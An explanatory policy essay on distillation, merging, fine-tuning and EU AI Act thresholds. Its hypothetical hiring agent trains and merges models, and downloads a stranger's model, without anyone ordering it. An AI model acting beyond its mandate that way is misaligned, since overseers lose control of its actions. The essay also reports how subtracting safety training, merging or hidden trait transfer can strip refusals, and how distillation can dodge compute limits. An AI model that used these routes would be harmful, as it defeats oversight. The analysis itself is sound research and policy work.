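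Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to be better at fine-tuning other models, using 324 sessions in which leading models had successfully trained smaller ones. Its score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's 27.8% in the same set-up. Fine-tuning can therefore make a modest model capable of producing further derived models.

In the most ambitious result, from *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight GPUs to each of four agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and asked them to improve Qwen3-4B-Base in six skills at once, without advice from people or help from a stronger model. In 104 hours, the agents raised its average score from 15.9 to 67.3, while the official fine-tuned version scored 66.5. On a second set of tests that the agents did not know about, the score rose from 9.2 to 48.2, and the official version scored 47.9. The campaign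 took 500 jobs and cost about $12,000. Every new best model after the first 21 hours combined the training of several agents. Zhou and colleagues could trace each model's descent only because their software recorded every step.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), reports similar progress in the company's own AI research. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) gives an early "No", but producing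 a Q1 requires far less than automating the whole field.

### Three measures that disagree

A rule that treats a heavily modified model as new needs a measure of modification, and there are three obvious candidates:

- **Training compute:** the FLOP spent on the fine-tune, usually as a share of the FLOP spent on the parent. The EU's one-third threshold is a measure of this kind.
- **Distance between weights:** ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖, where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
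- **Change in behaviour:** the share of test inputs on which the parent and the fine-tune disagree.

The compute used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. A FLOP count would not distinguish fine-tuning on insecure code, which made GPT-4o hostile, from fine-tuning on secure code, which did not. In PostTrainBench, post-training under the same ten-hour limit greatly improved function calling but barely affected competition mathematics.

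The distance between two models' weights can overstate or understate how differently they behave. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, would change nearly every number in the layer's matrices without changing the model's answers. A small correction to the weights can have a large effect if it responds to the right feature. For an input x, a rank-1 correction adds b(a·x) to the output, where a·x measures how strongly a feature is present and b is what the correction adds when it is. In a model that screens job applications, a correction that responds only to mentions of a career break would not affect other applications, however large b is, but it could lead the model to reject every applicant who mentions one.

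The same example shows the weakness of testing behaviour. If 30 of the 1,000 past applications mention a career break, the corrected model can disagree with Q on at most 3% of them. At a tolerance of 5%, it would pass as the same model even if it rejected all 30.

The measured difference in behaviour also depends on the scale. By the main PostTrainBench score, Gao and colleagues' fine-tune was slightly more than twice as good as its parent at training models. On a shorter version of the benchmark, which counts only improvement over the untrained model, the score rose ninefold, from 5.8 to 53.3. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that safety tests usually measure how safe a model is at one moment, so faults that a fine-tune inherited can be mistaken for effects of the fine-tuning.

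Suppose Q has two fine-tunes besides Q1. One comes from a long, cautious run on text much like Q's original training data, and the other from a short rank-1 run on a few hundred harsh hiring decisions. The figures below are invented, except for Q1's compute.

| Fine-tune of Q | Training compute | Distance from Q's weights | Disagreements with Q on 1,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long run on familiar text | 3×10^21 FLOP | 0.5% | 10 |
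| Q1 | 3×10^20 FLOP | 0.8% | 80 |
| Short run on harsh decisions | 3×10^18 FLOP | 0.1% | 300 |

Compute, distance and behaviour each rank the three models differently. A compute rule would single out the long run, which changed almost nothing for applicants, and a distance rule would single out Q1. Only a behavioural rule would single out the short run, which did the most harm. But compute is the only measure a company can estimate before training starts. Measuring distance requires both sets of weights, and measuring behaviour requires a finished model and well-chosen test cases. A legislator who wants companies to know their duties in advance will therefore favour compute, which ranks the short run lowest.

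## Distilled and merged models

Q1 has a single parent. The other two models that the hiring agent made have more complicated origins. The agent trained S on P's answers, and it made Q3 by merging Q1 with a stranger's model, Q2.

### How distillation works

A language model gives a score to every possible next word and converts the scores into probabilities. Distillation trains a *student* model to give the same probabilities as a *teacher*. The method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) divides each score z by a number T, the *temperature*, before the conversion:

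pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose P is summarising a CV and has reached the words "worked as a". It gives "nurse" a score of 4, "carer" 2 and "porter" 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and at T = 2 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The T = 2 probabilities show the student more clearly that "carer" was a plausible alternative, and the answer "nurse" alone would not show this at all.

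Training then reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how far the student is from its targets:

loss = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − λ log q\*

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T. The T² compensates for the first term's smaller gradients at high temperatures. The second term rewards the student for giving a high ordinary probability, q\*, to the correct word in the training data, and λ sets the weight of that term. *In Teacher We Trust* (2016) uses this two-part loss, without the T², to train small models that detect pedestrians.

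Many developers skip the probabilities and simply fine-tune the student on the teacher's finished answers. The hiring agent made S this way.

The student copies none of the teacher's weights in either method, so its own weights start as either random numbers or those of an existing model. A student that starts from an existing model has two ancestors, one through its weights and one through its training data, and different companies may have made them.

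### The R1-Distill models

The Chinese company DeepSeek created a well-known example in January 2025. It had just built R1, a model with 671 billion weights that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and wanted smaller models with the same skill. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company trained four Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba and two Llama models from the US company Meta, each for two to three passes over 800,000 examples produced with R1. DeepSeek reports that the resulting models, which have names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, reason better than the original instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama.

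That model descends from Qwen through its weights and from R1 through its training data. DeepSeek is responsible for it, and its behaviour probably resembles R1's more on maths problems than on subjects the 800,000 examples did not cover. For practical purposes it is a Qwen, since DeepSeek tells users in its model card to run the distilled models in the same way as Qwen or Llama models.

The shared name has misled people. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta and Ugarte (2025) put 1,260 test questions to "DeepSeek-R1 (70b version)" and judged 12% of its answers unsafe, compared with 1.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. The only model of that size in DeepSeek's list is a Llama model distilled from R1, so the 12% is almost certainly that model's score and not R1's.

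Sources can disagree about which model's weights a distilled model started from. *DeepSeek-R1* lists plain Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B as the starting points for two of its distilled models. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) instead lists the "Instruct" versions, which have had extra training to follow instructions and usually to refuse dangerous requests. If the "Instruct" listing is wrong, a reader who relied on it might assume that the distilled models inherited safety training that their starting models never had.

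It makes most sense to count each R1-Distill model as a new model and to record both its ancestors. Calling it a version of R1 ignores where its weights came from, and calling it a fine-tuned Qwen ignores the source of the skill people use it for.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits that never appear in its training data. Cloud and colleagues found this in their 2025 study with the misaligned GPT-4.1 model and named it *subliminal learning*. In their basic experiment, they instructed a teacher to love owls and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The instruction about owls was not in the student's training data, but after fine-tuning the student named the owl as its favourite animal more often.

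Later experiments show how much depends on whether teacher and student started from the same model.

| Experiment | What the teacher passed on | Student from the same starting model | Student from a different one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | love of cats, through a million number sequences | names cats in 57–80% of answers | names cats in a few percent of answers |
| Dubiński and colleagues | skill at counting letters, through answers to unrelated questions | accuracy rises from 27.3% to 59.8% | accuracy stays near 9.8% |
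| Tang and colleagues | love of an animal, through number sequences | median gain of 35.3 percentage points | median gain of 2.5 points |

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, gave the same data from a Qwen teacher to a Qwen student and a Llama student. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained the failed student directly to count letters, and its score rose to 80.9%, which showed that it could learn the task. The medians from Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, cover only the students that beat every control. Of the students built from the teacher's own starting model, 97% beat every control, compared with 14% of those with a different architecture. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between Qwen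 and OLMo, another open model family.

One explanation is that a model has accidental links between words and numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which raising the probability of "owl" also raised the probability of "087". A teacher model with a preference for owls would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student model with the same links would develop that preference as it learned to write "087". A model from another laboratory has different links, so the same numbers would have little effect on it. Researchers still dispute the mechanism.

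A teacher can pass a preference to a student built from a different starting model. Tang and colleagues also let students write ordinary text while the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But when they removed animal names from the probabilities in one pairing, from a smaller model to a larger one, almost nothing passed. Feng and colleagues studied ordinary written answers from a teacher that favoured Catholicism. About one answer in 200 contained a hint such as "grace" or "reverence", and a stricter filter roughly halved the effect on one student. Much of the transfer between unrelated models therefore seems to depend on traces that a more careful filter could catch.

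The effect extends beyond favourite animals. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game, then trained students only on number sequences the teacher had generated. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Training may also strengthen a different trait in the student more than the teacher's own. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found this in 75.3% of its evaluations. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could increase its student's preference for green more than for emerald.

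It is less clear how reliably this happens in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect vanished under full fine-tuning and peaked at middling adapter ranks. Feng and colleagues corrected part of this result. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest-rank adapters picked up the trait most strongly. With 25,800 sequences, a student trained with a rank-1 adapter named cats in 87% of answers, compared with 3% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning also passed on the trait when they supplied up to a million sequences.

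Nief and colleagues also found that one student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when given the standing instructions it had trained with, but in only 12.9% without them, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. An inspector who tests a student without its usual instructions could easily miss an inherited trait.

A student with the same starting model as its teacher is still a separate model, because its weights and much of its behaviour differ. But clean training data is weak evidence that the student lacks the teacher's faults. If the starting models differ, the training data is a much better guide to what the student picked up from the teacher. An inspector therefore needs to know both the student's teacher and its starting model. An inspector who has the starting model can also examine how the weights changed. Amjith and colleagues did this for students trained on numbers, and could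 identify the trait of nearly every one.

### How merging works

Merging leaves the data alone and does arithmetic on the weights. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base a *task vector*. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing* (2025) gives the general formula for a merged model:

merged = base + Σ λᵢ × (fine-tuneᵢ − base)

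Each λ sets how much of one fine-tune's change to include. Suppose Q had only three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Q1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Q2 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Q3, if each λ is 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Q3, if each λ is 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

With two fine-tunes, setting each λ to 0.5 gives a plain average of their weights. The third weight returns to its value in Q under both settings because the two fine-tunes moved it in opposite directions.

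The parents of a merged model normally need a common ancestor because unrelated models store the same skill in different places. Suppose two laboratories each train a model with two neurons that gives an applicant 3 points for a degree and 1 point for a driving licence. In one model, neuron 1 detects the degree and neuron 2 the licence, and in the other the roles are swapped. Averaging the weights makes each neuron respond at half strength to both qualifications and add 2 points per full unit of response. The merged model then gives 2 points for a degree and 2 for a licence, although its parents agreed on every applicant. Two fine-tunes of one base avoid this problem because a short fine-tune rarely moves a skill to a different neuron. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that adding two task vectors to a shared base produced internal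 activity close to the sum of what each produced alone.

### What a merged model inherits

Safety training works by changing a model's weights, so merging can dilute or remove the safeguards it adds. The 2022 work on task arithmetic showed that developers could subtract a task vector as well as add one. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that subtracting the changes made by safety training can recover a version without the safeguards.

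*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured dilution by merging the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each with its own untuned base, in nine proportions. Safety scores on a test of toxic text fell as the share of the base rose, then levelled off near the base's own score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%.

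*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues from these results that the base is a "Safety Floor", meaning that a merge with it is always at least as safe as the base alone. That was roughly true for these two models on these two tests, but the arithmetic does not guarantee it. The survey warns that a merged model may behave unsafely in ways that none of its parents did. For example, suppose Q refuses a dangerous request whenever an internal signal exceeds 0.5, and the signal is normally 1.0. Q1 and Q2 each lower it by 0.3, so both still refuse at 0.7. If the agent adds both changes in full, the signal falls to 0.4 and Q3 complies.

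No parent's evaluation therefore applies to the child as a whole. The hazardous-knowledge scores suggest that a report on a parent's knowledge may remain roughly accurate after a merge with a close relative, but a report on its refusals is much less likely to. Evaluations of a parent are also more useful for finding faults in the child than for ruling them out. If testers found a fault in Q2, the company should look for it in Q3, but it should test Q3 even if they found none.

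### What the licences pass on

Open-weight licences treat models that inherit another model's weights differently from models trained on its outputs. R1 has the permissive MIT licence, which allows derivative works, including distillation to train other language models, according to Novita AI's copy of DeepSeek's model card. DeepSeek's release note extends this permission to people who only buy answers through its paid service. DeepSeek's terms therefore allow both fine-tunes that contain R1's weights and student models trained only on R1's answers.

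The R1-Distill models also have to satisfy the licences of the models they were built from. The four Qwen-based ones started from models under Apache 2.0, another permissive licence, and DeepSeek publishes them under MIT. The Llama-based ones come with more conditions. NVIDIA lists both MIT and Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License for the 8-billion-weight version, and adds the notice "Built with Llama". The notice identifies Llama as the source of the weights, although the model's name puts DeepSeek-R1, the source of the training data, first.

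A developer can change the licence terms of its own models more freely than those of another developer's models. OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, records that DeepSeek's V3-Base has a separate model licence, while R1, which DeepSeek built on it, is claimed to be fully under MIT. DeepSeek could choose new terms for R1 because it controlled both models, but it could not change Llama's terms.

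A licence that covers only copies and modifications of a model's weights would not cover a student model trained on that model's answers, because the student contains neither. To cover the student, the terms must mention outputs, as DeepSeek's do in permitting such training. A licence cannot settle whether the student is a new system, because two companies could publish identical models under licences that define a derivative differently.

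### Q3 and S

Q3 inherits weights from Q by two routes, so Q's licence matters to the company even though the agent made the merge. The company also has to find out what terms the stranger attached to Q2 and whether the agent read them before downloading it.

Q2 also poses a safety risk. If the stranger trained it on text from another fine-tune of Q, it could have picked up an unwanted habit from that model even if the text looked harmless, because both models started from Q. The merge may then have carried the habit into Q3. Even Q2's complete training data would not rule this out, so the company has to test Q3 directly, under the instructions it uses for ranking applicants.

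If the company can use P only through a paid service, the agent had to start S from some other small model. P's hidden traits are then unlikely to have passed strongly to S, but its visible habits would pass easily. If P's summaries tended to leave out the reasons for a career break, S would learn to leave them out too, and anyone who compared the summaries with the CVs could see it. P's safety report would not show whether S does this. It also would not show whether S refuses dangerous requests, because CV summaries contain few refusals for S to imitate. The company's contract for P determines whether it was allowed to train S on P's answers.

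## When EU law counts a modified model as a new model

The EU's AI Act regulates models and systems separately. A company that ranks job applicants with AI has duties because of what its system does, whichever model it uses. Developers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, have other duties because so many products depend on these models. They must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties fall on the model's provider, so it matters when someone who changes a model becomes the provider of a new one.

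According to the Act's preamble, fine-tuning can turn one general-purpose model into another, but the Act contains no test for when this happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) address this gap. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces these rules, and it bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

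Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

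### Two compute thresholds

The European Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. It chose compute because that combines the model's size and the amount of training data in a single number, and 10^23 because that is typical for a model with a billion weights. Its eight example models have between 600 million and 3.8 billion weights and took between 7.5×10^22 and 6.5×10^23 FLOP to train. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had found at least 201 models above the threshold.

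The criterion is only "indicative", so a model can be classified differently from what it suggests. One of the Commission's examples is a model that can only transcribe speech, which is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. A model below the compute threshold still counts as general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks.

The Act itself sets the higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of widespread harm specific to the most capable models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model is not among the most capable, but not by citing its safeguards.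 The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

In the hiring case, P is far above the higher line. Q, at 6×10^24 FLOP, is a general-purpose model without presumed systemic risk.

A provider can estimate compute from the model or from the hardware. For large language models, the guidelines give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights (not the hiring case's model P) and D the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. If Q has 70 billion weights and learned from 14 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 6×10^24. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. One H100 chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP a second, running at half speed for a week, performs about 3×10^20 FLOP. The hiring agent could therefore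 have made Q1 with one rented chip in a week.

### Changes by the original provider

The European Commission considers a model's *lifecycle* to begin with the large pre-training run, the main training run on a large amount of data that builds the model's general abilities. Whatever the provider then does to the model, or has someone else do, the result counts as the same model, both before and after release. The Commission's reason is that developers distil, compress and merge their models so often that it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

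The lifecycle rule combines two of the five tests, same ancestry and same responsible person. If P's laboratory used another 10^26 FLOP to train P to reason about job applications, the result would still be P under the Act, even if it behaved quite differently and had a new name.

The provider's duties can still change under this rule. The provider must keep documentation up to date throughout the model's lifecycle and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing the risks. A model can also move into a higher class. If Q's publisher added more than 4×10^24 FLOP of further training, the total would cross 10^25 FLOP and the publisher would have to notify the Commission.

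### Changes by anyone else

A *downstream modifier* changes a general-purpose model but is neither its original provider nor acting on that provider's behalf. The Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

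The threshold is a proportion because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. An ordinary fine-tune doesn't change the number of weights, so that number cancels out in the formula above. The fine-tune therefore exceeds the one-third threshold only if the modifier trained the model on more than a third as many tokens as its original developer did. For the imagined Q, a third is about 4.7 trillion tokens. The agent used about 700 million to make Q1, counting every repeat.

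A modifier whose model counts as new has lighter duties than the original provider. It has to document only the modification, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the new training data. A modifier based outside the EU generally also has to appoint a representative there.

If the original model already has systemic risk, a modifier who uses more than a third as much compute as its training took becomes the provider of another model with systemic risk. The modifier must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and keep it secure. The guidelines limit the documentation, copyright and data-summary duties to the modification, but set no such limit for the risk duties. That seems right, because nobody can assess the danger of a modification apart from the model it changes. For P, the modifier would have to use more than 3.3×10^25 FLOP, which is over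 five times the compute used to train Q from scratch.

### What counts as training compute

The annex to the guidelines uses two compute totals. For a model without systemic risk, training compute covers the operations that directly update the weights. To decide whether a model passes 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider needs to add up all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

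| Counts towards the cumulative total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Testing the model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including answers that the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training the weights that went into a merge | Training the parent model in a distillation |
| Training any existing weights used as a starting point | Training helper models, such as those that score answers |

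If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 answers counts. The developer's estimate of the compute has to be accurate to within 30%.

The guidelines do not deal with merged models whose parents share an ancestor, as Q3's do. Q1 and Q2 each contain Q's training, so adding their totals under the rule on merged weights counts it twice and gives just over 1.2×10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk line. A merge that took a few minutes would then put Q3 in the same class as P. It makes more sense to count Q's training once, because it happened only once. Q3 then has about 6×10^24 FLOP plus whatever the stranger spent on Q2.

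For S, the annex does the opposite and excludes all of P's training compute, because P is a parent in a distillation. The compute used to generate P's answers does count towards the cumulative total, since the answers are private. Without the exclusion, a CV summariser trained for a few thousand dollars would be presumed to pose systemic risk. But the exclusion also means that a student that has learned much of a powerful teacher's skill can look like a very small model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways to get round compute thresholds.

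If the agent made S by fine-tuning an existing small model, the one-third rule applies to that model. A third of the compute used to train any model above 10^23 FLOP is at least 3.3×10^22 FLOP, about 17 times what S took. If P's laboratory had made S, S might instead belong to P's lifecycle, because the Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it unclear where one model ends and another begins. The exception would be if S's own training was extensive enough to count as a new large pre-training run.

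### How the rule changed before adoption

The Commission first published a much stricter draft in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which opened for comment in April 2025. The final text came out three months later.

| | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | more than 10^22 FLOP and able to generate text or images | more than 10^23 FLOP and able to generate language, or images or video from text |
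| Provider's own later changes | a distinct model above about 3×10^21 FLOP | always the same model |
| Changes by others | provider above about 3×10^21 FLOP | provider above a third of the original's compute |
| Changes by others to a model with systemic risk | provider above about 3×10^24 FLOP | provider above a third of the original's compute |
| Changes by others that bring a model's total above 10^25 FLOP | provider of a model with systemic risk | no separate condition |

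The Commission raised the lower threshold tenfold after deciding that some of the small models behind the draft figure were unrepresentative because they were research projects by universities and non-profits. The draft's fixed threshold for modifiers also treated large and small models unequally. Someone fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights would have reached it after about 8 billion tokens, compared with 560 billion for a model with one billion weights.

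Replacing the draft's fixed threshold with a proportional one raised the threshold for Q by a factor of 600, from 3.3×10^21 to 2×10^24 FLOP. Under the draft, Q1 would have been within a factor of 11 of the threshold.

Removing the last condition in the table left a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and another modifies it with 1.5×10^24 more. The total is above 10^25, but the second company is not a provider under the one-third criterion because it added only a sixth of the original compute. The original developer's model stayed below 10^25. The Commission could still argue that crossing 10^25 is itself a significant change in systemic risk, but under the draft it would not have needed to make that argument.

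Neither threshold had changed by the autumn of 2026. The EU amended the Act that year through the Digital Omnibus regulation, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from July, still gives 10^23 as the criterion for general-purpose models, and *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the 10^25 threshold as in force in September.

### Q1 and the price of ignorance

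One third of Q's compute is 2×10^24 FLOP. The run that made Q1 used 3×10^20 FLOP, about 6,700 times less, so by this criterion the company is not the provider of a new general-purpose model.

The company can make this comparison only if it knows Q's compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission uses the threshold for the model's class instead. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the line becomes a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP, which is a sixtieth of the line for a company that knows Q's compute.

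The table turns these figures into money, assuming an H100 that runs at half speed and rents for $3 an hour.

| | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run that made Q1 | 3×10^20 | 170 | $500 |
| Line in the April 2025 draft | 3.3×10^21 | 1,900 | $5,600 |
| Final line if Q's compute is unknown | 3.3×10^22 | 19,000 | $56,000 |
| Final line if Q's compute is known | 2×10^24 | 1.1 million | $3.3 million |

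Two companies could therefore do the same $100,000 fine-tune of Q, and only the one that lacked Q's training figures would become a provider. That company would take on heavier duties through no fault of its own.

One argument for the fallback is that it is the lowest figure that could be right, since any model above the 10^23 criterion has a one-third threshold of at least 3.3×10^22 FLOP. A higher default would let modifiers benefit from not asking developers how much compute they used. The fallback also gives companies a reason to prefer models whose developers publish their compute, or at least the number of training tokens, because compute can be estimated from that number and the number of weights in the model's file. But it penalises modifiers for missing information that only the developer can provide. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing its own compute estimates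 for popular open-weight models.

### Small modifications that add up

Companies often fine-tune a model repeatedly as new data arrives. The one-third criterion refers to the compute used for "the modification", and the guidelines do not specify whether successive runs by the same company count together.

Suppose the hiring agent repeats the Q1 run every night, starting each time from the previous night's model. If the compute from all the runs is added together, the company will reach the fallback line after 111 nights and the known-compute line after about 18 years. If each run is counted separately, the company will never reach either line.

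Adding up one company's runs is the better reading. The Commission expects a model to change significantly after training with this much compute, and the training has much the same effect whether it takes one night or a hundred. If each run counted separately, a company could avoid the rule by dividing one large run into four. Q also has to remain the baseline. If each night's model became the "original" for the next, the threshold would keep rising as the company approached it.

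It is harder to say what should happen when different people do the training runs. Suppose the stranger used 1.5×10^24 FLOP to make Q2 and the company fine-tuned Q2 with another 10^24. Together they used more than a third of Q's training compute, but neither did so alone. Holding the company responsible for the total would be harsh, because it may be unable to find out how much the stranger used. But if nobody is responsible, a long chain of modifiers could transform a model without anyone documenting the result.

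### A modification that nobody ordered

Only a person, company or public body can be a provider, so the agent can't be one. The provider could be the company that set the agent to work, the seller of the agent, or the laboratory that developed P.

The European Commission leaves the question of who counts as the modifier to case-by-case assessment and suggests that control over the model's weights may be an important factor. The company is the obvious modifier of Q1, because Q1 was made with the company's data and its weights are on the company's server. If the agent had worked in the seller's cloud and the company could only send applications and receive scores, the seller would be a stronger candidate. P's laboratory is the least likely of the three because it has never held Q1.

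It is fairer to hold the company responsible, even if it never asked for a model, and to take its ignorance into account when setting any fine. To "have" a model developed, as a provider does, suggests a deliberate order, but the compute criterion does not depend on intention. The company also gave the agent a task, a budget and access to computers, and it is still using the result. Excusing it would reward companies for giving agents vague instructions.

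Keeping the model in-house would not help the company either. The duties apply once a model is on the EU market, and the Commission includes models used for internal processes that affect people's rights in the EU. Ranking job applicants could well qualify. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns that models companies never release may fall under the Act. Q1 and Q3 fall outside these rules because they involve too little compute, but an agent with a larger budget could change that. Reaching the fallback threshold costs $56,000, which an agent at a medium-sized company could spend, so anyone who lets agents train models should limit how much compute they can use.

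### Who answers below the threshold

If the company is not a provider, someone else may be responsible for the changes in Q1. The guidelines don't address this. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, infers from that omission that the original provider remains responsible for changes that others make below the threshold.

This is hard to accept for open-weight models. Q's publisher does not know that Q1 exists, so it cannot document it. The lifecycle rule does not cover Q1 either, because it applies only to what the provider does or has done on its behalf. On a strict reading, the rules for general-purpose models do not require anyone to document how Q1 differs from Q. The rules for high-risk systems fill part of the gap. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the provider of an agent built on someone else's model has to obtain the model's documentation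 and take its known limitations into account. In the hiring case, however, that documentation would describe Q, not Q1.

Orrick notes an exception, which the guidelines take from the EU's general guide to product rules. A company that puts a modified model on the market under its own name or trademark becomes the model's provider, regardless of how much compute the modification used. If the hiring company sold Q3 to other employers under its own brand, it would become the provider despite the factor of 6,700.

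### Is compute the right measure?

A company can calculate its compute in advance from a rental bill with simple multiplication. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that the compute criterion was fairly straightforward. In April 2025 the AI Office considered benchmarks, the obvious alternative, too immature to rely on.

Training compute is easy to calculate but may be hard for a regulator to verify. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the thresholds rely on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check. For most fine-tuning, this hardly matters, because a company that understated its compute tenfold would still be hundreds of times below the line for Q. Misreporting matters more for laboratories close to 10^25, but the Commission can now ask them for records. Neither the wide margin nor the power to request records helps when an agent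 makes a model without telling anyone, because the company cannot report a run it doesn't know about.

The high threshold also spares small firms. In its FAQ, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most developers can build on existing models without much paperwork. The Commission has largely achieved this, since reaching the threshold for a model like Q costs $3.3 million.

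The strongest evidence against using compute as the test is emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that a short, narrow fine-tune can cause with less than 5×10^18 FLOP, which is 400,000 times below the line for Q. Lowering the line would not solve the problem. Of the three invented fine-tunes of Q compared earlier, the harmless long run would nearly have reached the strict line in the draft, while the harmful short run would have been about 1,000 times below it.

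A defender of the rule can reply that most of the duties at stake are about paperwork and copyright. These duties concern how much new data went into the model, and compute is quite a good measure of that. If Q3 treats applicants unfairly, the rules for high-risk systems are the place to deal with it. I have no good answer to this reply for models of Q's class.

The reply is weaker for models with systemic risk, where the duties are about dangerous behaviour. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold for these models by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. That is fair to expect for the loss of safeguards, which is well documented, but less fair for emergent misalignment, which is harder to predict. The AI Office assumed in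 April 2025 that no downstream modification had yet changed systemic risk significantly, but it gave no evidence for this.

The Commission has some discretion to treat modifiers as providers below the one-third threshold, because the threshold is indicative and the underlying test is whether the change is significant. This discretion is hard to use because the Commission says in its published answers that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. A small company that relied on this would have reason to feel misled by a stricter decision.

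Another option is to sort modifications by kind. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Hacker and Holweg that would count system prompts, document search and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and major fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards) as substantial. This would catch some drastic changes that use too little compute to trigger a compute rule. It would also cover many small developers, because reinforcement learning is now routine. The proposal leaves open where minor fine-tuning becomes major, so Q1 could count as either.

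The remaining objection is that whether a training run produces a new model depends on who carries it out. If Q's publisher spent 3×10^24 FLOP on further training, Q would remain one model, but if the company did the same training with the same data, there would be two. The Commission is deciding who owes a duty, though the distinction would be absurd if the purpose were to describe models. Q's publisher already has duties for everything it does to Q, so a second model would mostly add a second set of documents. When the company makes the change, the publisher cannot document it, so the law has to give that duty to someone else.

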